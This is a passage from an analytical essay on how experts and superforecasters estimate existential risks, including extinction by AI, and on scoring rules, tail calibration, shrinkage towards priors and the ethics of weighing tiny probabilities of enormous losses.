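The tournament did little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the first private forecasts of extinction by AI were 6% for AI experts and 0.5% for superforecasters. By the end they were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio only fell from 12 to about 8, and Karger cautions that news during those months could explain the change.

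In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with this second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

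FRI then brought together 22 people, half chosen roughly for their concern about AI and half for their scepticism. The concerned group's typical forecast of extinction by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptical group's was 0.1%. After each person had worked on the question for 50 to 100 hours, the two groups understood each other's arguments, but their forecasts had barely changed. Participants also said how their forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. The most informative event would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

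Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes include extinction, and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in well-being. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore overstates how much the two groups disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

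### Where participants would put the money

FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would allocate $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups answered before and after the tournament. AI received the largest share every time, except when the superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament and put nuclear weapons first.

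The superforecasters supported work on AI even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more good there even if nuclear risk deserved more money in total. The superforecasters also thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. People whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold can still agree on the next grant if they all think the field is neglected and that money would help.

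### Surveys of AI researchers

The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed many more AI researchers, who had less time for each answer. In 2022 it asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines outperformed people at every task. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The median alone does not show that many researchers thought the danger substantial.

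These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's 3% for AI experts, because the 2023 question had no deadline and included outcomes that people would survive. The 2022 question also required the probabilities of all outcomes to add up to 100%. A researcher who thought extinction had a one in a million chance would have had to enter 0.0001% and adjust the other answers to fit, which probably encouraged rounding to zero or 1%.

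The choice of respondents affects estimates at least as much as the wording of the question. In a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, the median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. That outcome is much broader than extinction, and people who consider the danger negligible seldom choose such work.

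### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

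Individual forecasters in neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The largest errors on AI were in the same direction. Participants had estimated how soon AI systems would reach certain scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They had also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

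| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progressing faster than expected would explain all four results, so they are not independent, and they favour the experts' forecasts by less than the roughly 65 to 1 that independent results would give. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be removed directly from the air and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

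### Why this does not test the extinction forecasts

FRI found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-run risk. The least accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the most accurate quarter. Karger had half expected this, because people who disagreed about the end of the century had made similar forecasts for the next few years, when an exponential curve would still look nearly flat.

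If AI caused human extinction by 2100, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts, and even reaching 2100 without it would barely show whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were more accurate. The superforecasters' median probability of avoiding extinction by AI was 99.62% and the AI experts' was 97%, so avoiding it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent repetitions of the period.

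The errors on AI progress bear somewhat on the risk forecasts, because tournament participants disagreed partly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time. In a later survey that asked them to assume artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone who now thinks early arrival is more likely therefore has a reason to go above the superforecasters' original figure. But even under that assumption the two medians differed sixfold, because the groups also disagreed about whether advanced AI would have the means and the incentive to kill everyone, which olympiad results cannot settle.

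### Asking for very small probabilities

FRI put the same questions to several hundred members of the public recruited online. Their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. For extinction by AI it was 2%, close to the experts' median. FRI then asked the same people again, this time in odds and with a list of unlikely events and their known probabilities. The medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI, which is a 600,000-fold drop for AI even though the respondents were given no new information about it.

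The list may have helped people put a number on "extremely unlikely", but it may also have suggested the answers. When FRI removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. The first set of answers could be just as unreliable, because someone asked for a percentage may think of 1% as the smallest natural reply. The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which change had the greater effect.

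Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee said in a personal comment that they expected the effect to be weaker for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker could still change a forecast by a factor of 600.

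Knowing other subjects well does little to help people give probabilities that match their stated outlook. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

Superforecasters' estimates also seem inconsistent. In the tournament, their median estimate was a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, defined as a war that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. In a later FRI study, a different group of superforecasters estimated a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. A war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second probability should be much higher. The five extra years and the change of group may explain some of the difference, but the more likely explanation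 is that people respond more to the word "catastrophe" than to the number of deaths that defines it.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, an FRI post, describes a general problem behind such results, which is that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but give an unlikely event too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Rounding has similar effects. A person who thinks extinction has a one in 50,000 chance may write 0%, which removes the risk, or 1%, which multiplies it by 500. Five superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause at exactly zero.

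In 2022, Karger and his co-authors suggested that forecasters draw trees of the steps leading to a disaster, so that they estimate several moderate probabilities instead of one tiny one. They also recommended consistency checks, such as whether the forecast chance of war in the next three years is at least as high as the chance in any one of those years. These checks can expose a contradiction before the outcome is known, although a consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong.

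### Scoring very small probabilities

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, despite its weak penalty for errors in small probabilities. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is worse than the best possible one by

(f − p)².

A forecast of 0.01% when the true chance is 1% therefore adds 0.000098 to the expected Brier score, slightly less than the 0.0001 added by a forecast of 51% when the true chance is 50%. But the first error makes expected harm a hundred times too low, while the second makes it 2% too high.

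The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, penalizes the first error about 180 times as heavily as the second. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty for saying 0.01% when the truth is 1% is almost four times the penalty for saying 1% when the truth is 0.01%. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, and no later success can offset it. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for existential risk partly for this reason.

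They also report a dispute over whether to go further and penalise underestimates more than is needed to elicit honest forecasts, because missing a real threat to humanity is so much worse than a false alarm. They oppose this because the scoring rule would no longer be proper, and forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate. They think forecasters should report unbiased probabilities and policymakers should then allow for the difference in stakes. That seems right, since policymakers might otherwise adjust for the stakes when forecasters had already done so.

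Even a better rule needs data. If the event never happens, it takes about 300 independent questions to favour a forecaster who says 0.01% over one who says 1% by 20 to 1, and about 30,000 to favour one who says 0.0001% over one who says 0.01% by the same odds. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* gives the UK lottery as an example of a tiny probability that is reliable. Anyone could calculate that a given set of numbers had a one in 13,983,816 chance of winning, because the mechanism was known. Forecasters of extinction have neither a known mechanism nor past cases to work from.

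FRI has been testing different ways of asking for estimates, using events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger said that in early results from a few hundred people, some methods gave better answers than others. These tests could identify bad methods, but people who learn to judge lightning deaths accurately may still be wrong about engineered pathogens.

### Checking the tail of a whole distribution

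Even when forecasters give a full distribution of losses, no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a wrong tail. *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hannaoui, 2026) summarises a proof of this by the statisticians Brehmer and Strokorb. For any such rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution.

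Two forecasts can have almost the same score and imply very different expected harm. Suppose losses follow a thin-tailed distribution, and a forecaster mixes that distribution with a one in a million chance of a power law with a tail exponent of 1. The forecast's density is at least 0.999999 times the true density everywhere, so its expected logarithmic score is worse by at most about one millionth. But the power law makes the forecast's mean infinite.

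Allen and colleagues proposed a more direct check in 2025, called tail calibration. It has two parts, for losses above a high threshold t:

- **Occurrence:** the share of cases in which the loss passes t should match the average probability that the forecasts gave to passing it.
- **Severity:** when a loss y does pass t, the forecaster calculates [F(y) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)], where F is the forecast probability of a loss no larger than the value in brackets. Over many cases, the results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are close to 1, the losses beyond the threshold are larger than the forecasts implied.

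Hannaoui applied both parts to forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions in the United States over two seasons, pooling the states to get enough data. Two of the models he shows had well-calibrated tails and two did not. The calibration of all the teams' combined forecast worsened as the horizon lengthened from the same week to a month ahead. For several of these comparisons, he had to set the threshold at the 75th percentile, which is not extreme. With 56 weeks of data from one place, only about one observation would lie above the 99th percentile.

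Forecasters can also train a model directly to improve its tail calibration, but in the work Hannaoui describes, this made the rest of the forecast worse. In simulations, checking tail calibration at thresholds at or above the 95th percentile took about 100,000 observations, even when the forecast was exactly right. Collecting that many from weekly figures for 50 states would take more than 38 years.

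## When a tail estimate should be raised or lowered

No realistic set of past questions can show whether a forecast of one in a million is accurate, so anyone who receives such a number has to judge the reasoning behind it. Doubts about that reasoning are often grounds for raising a tiny probability, because the argument for it may contain a mistake. They can also be grounds for lowering a huge expected loss, and often are, because a large error can produce a huge estimate.

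### If the safety argument is flawed

A calculation of risk gives the chance of disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that one in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.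 A new calculation of one in a trillion would barely lower the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. But if the calculated risk were 10%, that possibility would hardly change the total.

An error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test predicted at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the decay of one of the particles. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where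 another expected metric ones.

Their main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", which might convert the whole planet into the same material. A group of physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps, so even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

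Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in safety arguments like the one made for it. These arguments relied partly on cosmic rays not having destroyed the Earth. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if most planets had been destroyed. Ord and colleagues use this as evidence that flaws are common. It is also evidence that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, because Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year after allowing for the problem.

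For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion people were alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments like the collider's were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for more analysis.

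That last term, the risk if the argument is flawed, is the hardest to estimate. In the one-in-a-billion example, the total is about one in 10,000 if this risk is one in ten, but only two in a billion if it is one in a million. To estimate it, an analyst has to ask how likely the disaster would seem without the argument, using whatever other evidence remains.

Independent safety arguments can justify a lower tail estimate, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. The Geneva collider's 2008 safety analysis gave three. First, any black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not, they should keep an electric charge that would let dense stars capture the ones that cosmic rays create. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, those stars would still have shown the damage. Ord and colleagues agree that the three arguments together are much stronger than any one alone,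 which suggests that one in 10,000 may be too high a probability for a flaw that undermines all three.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of that analysis, once spoke of a probability below 10^(−40). If the chance of a relevant mistake and the chance of disaster given a mistake were each only one in a trillion, the probability of disaster would still be 10^(−24), or 10^16 times higher. That is still far too small to worry about, so raising an estimate does not always make the risk important.

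The same correction applies to curves fitted to past disasters. Vasco Grilo's curves gave a median annual risk of extinction through war of about one in 16 trillion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that this method is misleading and that Stephen Clare's estimate of 0.0124% is right, the annual risk is about one in 8 million, two million times the median.

Doubt can also lower a probability, and usually would if the calculated risk were 99%. But an estimate of one in a billion can barely fall any further. Ord and colleagues also answer the more worrying objection that nobody can rule out disaster from any action, even dropping a pencil. Without a plausible mechanism, they argue, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply their argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the estimate of one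 in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two answers is still about one in 10 million.

### The optimiser's curse

When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they have probably overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

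The bias is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option chosen is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler reported in a correction the following year that a simulation error had made their numbers for this effect wrong, although the pattern still held.

The curse can be severe when estimates range over orders of magnitude. Suppose a foundation compares 30 threats that all have the same true expected harm, and its estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The threat that looks worst will typically seem about a hundred times worse than it is. Conversely, a government that picks the technology with the lowest estimated risk has probably underestimated that risk.

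### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst expected before seeing the estimate. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), the charity evaluator's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, illustrates this by comparing a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. That formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

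Karnofsky applies the same idea to charities. Suppose the prior for the value of an action is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates the value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is σ, the adjusted estimate is

X/(1 + σ²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and with an error of 10 it shrinks to 0.1. Karnofsky then supposes that the error is as large as the estimate, as it might be for a wild claim. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X²), so a claim of 100 shrinks to 0.01, a tenth of the adjusted value for a claim of 10. He uses this result against the argument that any chance of preventing human extinction must justify a donation because so much is at stake. For a large enough claim, he argues, even multiplying the claimed value by 0.01% to allow for doubt is not nearly cautious enough.

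This conclusion depends on the prior's thin tail. If the prior has a power-law tail with exponent α and the estimate X is large compared with its error σ, the amount to subtract is about σ²(1 + α)/X, a special case of a formula in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026). This amount gets smaller as the estimate grows. The table compares three priors, each with a scale of 1, when the error is also 1. The Cauchy prior has a tail exponent of 1.

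| Original estimate | Adjusted, bell-curve prior | Adjusted, double exponential prior | Adjusted, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 99.98 |

The bell-curve prior halves every estimate, while the Cauchy prior barely reduces the largest ones. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for companies that test changes to their products: if a few changes really have enormous effects, an enormous measured effect should be reduced very little.

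A fat-tailed prior discounts vague estimates much less than a thin-tailed one does. If the error is as large as the estimate, the Cauchy prior shrinks a claim of 10 to 0.89 and a claim of 100 to 0.95. Both discounts are heavy, but the larger claim no longer ends up with the smaller adjusted value. With a tail exponent below 1, the adjusted value would keep rising with the size of the claim. Karnofsky is therefore right that rough estimates of enormous stakes need large reductions, but his result that bigger claims deserve less weight does not hold for every prior.

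In the comments on the post, Ord agreed with Karnofsky that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but said, without explaining why, that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior was correct for an extravagant threat or for the collider. Karnofsky objected that giving one's own argument a 90% chance of being wrong, as Ord and colleagues had done, was the sort of arbitrary discount he opposed.

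The two methods conflict less than they appear to, because both move an estimate towards what one would believe without the argument for it. In the collider formula, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed serves as the prior. It is higher than the calculated risk, so the estimate rises. When a stranger claims to be able to save trillions of lives, the prior is far lower than the claim, so the estimate falls.

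Choosing the prior is difficult in practice. Companies can estimate one from thousands of past experiments, but even their staff sometimes doubt that old experiments are a good guide to a new product. Karnofsky says that he cannot usefully state his own prior for charities and relies partly on intuition. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. But taking the estimate at face value instead amounts to using an extremely wide prior.

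### Are probabilities of extinction by AI too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go beyond discounting one group of estimates and argue that governments should not rely on these numbers at all. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability, and they see only three ways to do so.

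Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect set of comparisons, and that the difference between predicting car accidents and predicting extinction by AI is one of degree.

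Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. No comparable record or theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less well supported, and the estimates do not address loss of control.

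Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal estimate. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

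They argue that a good record on other questions is not enough to justify trust in a forecaster's tail estimates, because a record cannot reveal exaggerated tail risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

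Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A general habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore detectable. But Narayanan and Kapoor's other point still holds, because skill with ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction by AI.

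They also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. Forecasters may be self-selected, as with the tournament's experts, and published medians may anchor the next panel. Logarithmic scoring also penalizes underestimates so severely that it encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

This last argument is weak. Because the scoring rule is proper, a forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.505%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a note that the median may be closer to what people call a true belief, but expected harm depends on the mean, so the scoring rule adds no bias here.

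They leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That principle is about state power and has no bearing on the probability. Ord and colleagues instead put the burden on the people whose experiment might kill everyone. Much of the dispute depends on whether building advanced AI is more like exercising an ordinary freedom or exposing other people to danger.

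*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers, and all seven astronauts died. Like AI forecasters, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The comparison is imperfect, since the engineers had evidence from earlier flights with the same seals. But the point about choice is sound, because a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and its decision will make sense only for some range of probabilities.

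Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risks, even if the danger turned out to be negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the danger is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. Their essay does not resolve this. It best supports the narrower conclusion that policymakers should not rely on a panel's estimate to choose a costly policy that would be right at 1% and wrong at 0.01%, because nobody can tell from the evidence which probability is closer to the truth.

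### How much future is at stake?

Even if the probability of a catastrophe is right, the loss it is multiplied by may be too large. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines calculations that count the lives of future generations. In one of them, Bostrom assumes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which would mean 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

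Thorstad first objects that the reduction must apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Many researchers who worry about extinction put the current risk at 15% to 20% per century. The reduction is therefore larger than it sounds, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive today can control.

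His second objection is that calculations often leave out other risks. Let v be the amount of life in one century and r the total risk of extinction per century, which stays constant. The expected future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth of life. Reducing this century's risk by f, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds f × v/r. A reduction of one percentage point is worth a full century of life if r is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20%. Constant danger makes preventing extinction less valuable, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards, yet people who think the world is very dangerous usually take this as a reason to spend more on prevention.

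Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the spending helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 when the total risk is 20% per century, or between $1,800 and $5,000 when it is 1%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

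The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks the case for preventing extinction depends heavily on this claim and that there are good reasons to doubt it. But using a single value of r hides the effect of that doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r remains at 20% and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century. Surviving this century is worth 5 centuries of life in the first case and 10,000 in the second, and the average is about 1,000. The optimistic case would add less than 5 centuries to the average only if its probability were below about one in 2,000. This average depends almost entirely on one unlikely possibility, so the scepticism that Karnofsky recommends for rough estimates of enormous value also applies to it.

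Thorstad's third objection is that calculations assume the population will stay near the maximum the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. If the world average settles at 1.66 children per woman, a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears gives only 20 to 30 billion future births, even without a catastrophe. Extinction would then mean the loss of fewer than 40 billion lives, including people alive today. But this projection assumes that a pattern a few decades old will last for many centuries. Even a 1% chance that 10 billion people live in each of the next 10,000 centuries would add a trillion expected lives.

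These objections reduce the value of future generations in the calculation, but not the number of people who would die in the catastrophe. Thorstad also warns that if researchers missed three important factors, they have probably missed others, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the answer.

### Doubts about the method

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise how researchers define and compare existential risks. One common definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp object that such definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two analysts can't reliably reproduce each other's results. Ord has estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, which journalists have repeatedly reported as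 the chance of extinction, a narrower outcome. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that his method justifies the scientific authority readers give to a number.

Some critics think that the field favours speculative dangers. They argue that researchers looking for a single event that could kill everyone can always imagine one when there are few data to rule it out, so AI ranks above climate change, for which the evidence is much better. The optimiser's curse partly supports this complaint, because the threats with the noisiest estimates are the most likely to top a list. Weak evidence is a reason to shrink an estimate towards a prior, but it does not show that the threat is small, and the threat could still rank first after the adjustment.

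Some of their other criticisms would raise estimates. They object to studying hazards one at a time, and recommend also considering how vulnerable and exposed societies are and how people respond. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the kind of emergency measure Weitzman wanted researched, might not look like a catastrophic risk by itself. But if a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return quickly. Treating war, eruptions and climate separately would leave out this combination and make the total too low.

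For the most speculative risks, Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test to keep researchers from spending time on highly improbable or fictional events. This is a sensible way to decide what to study first, but using it to estimate probabilities would replace some small numbers with zero. The test would also depend on the same kind of background knowledge that misled Kelvin. Someone who rejects a scenario as implausible still needs to estimate the chance that this judgment is wrong. Whether to disregard a small probability after accepting it is a separate question.

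## How much weight small chances of enormous losses should get

People who agree about every probability may still disagree about what to do. The simplest rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm. But under this rule, a remote chance of a large enough loss outweighs everything else, which many people find absurd. The rules philosophers have found that avoid this all have conclusions that are also hard to accept.

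### The argument for letting the tail decide

The argument has four premises:

1. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.
2. The value of an outcome grows in proportion to the number of good lives in it, without limit.
3. Extinction would prevent the lives of all future generations, as well as killing everyone alive.
4. The chance of extinction is not zero, and some actions can reduce it.

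Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. Safer roads would certainly save 1,000 people, while a research project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the research saves 8 lives in expectation and the roads are much better. If extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives, the figure Bostrom used, the research saves 10 million lives in expectation and is 10,000 times better than the roads.

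If only people alive today are counted, no disaster can kill more than 8 billion people, so a chance of extinction below one in 8 billion counts for less than one certain death. Smaller probabilities can dominate a decision only if far more than the present population is at stake.

Few people deny that extinction is possible, since giving it a probability of zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds. But the fourth premise also requires that an action lower the risk on balance. If a project is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected effect is zero, however much is at stake.

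### Parfit's comparison

The best-known defence of the third premise comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

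With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill another 80 million. Judged by deaths alone, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times larger than the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was worse because survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so most of human history may still lie ahead.

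Taleb and colleagues reach a more extreme conclusion than Parfit, whose comparison rests only on a large, finite future. They measure harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts, so permanent destruction does infinite harm, and destroying everything is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth.

Some philosophers reject the comparison because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born are not worse off, so on this view the second war is worse mainly because of the extra 80 million deaths. Parfit himself raised a difficulty for such views. A policy that ruins the environment also changes who meets whom, and so which children people have. After a few generations, everyone alive might owe their existence to the policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, even though it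 seems bad for the future.

Someone can agree with Parfit without accepting a figure like 10^16, because the expected size of the future depends heavily on later risks and on population, as Thorstad's objections show.

### A small risk and a small difference

A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. That probability is not tiny, and few people would board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing. The case for reducing such a risk therefore doesn't depend on counting future generations or on any unusual view about small probabilities.

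One project may still reduce the risk only by a tiny amount. Suppose 50,000 grants of $1 million each would together halve a 1% risk of extinction. If each contributes equally, one grant lowers the risk by one in 10 million. That still saves 800 lives in expectation, at $1,250 per life. For comparison, Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a GiveWell estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of a young child for about $3,710.

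Critics sometimes dismiss concern about a 1% risk as if it were nearly impossible. Advocates sometimes assume that a project is worthwhile because the risk it addresses is large, even though the size of the risk doesn't show that the project reduces it. If a $1 million grant lowers the risk by only one in a trillion, it saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation among people alive today, and can be justified only by its benefits to future generations.

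### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

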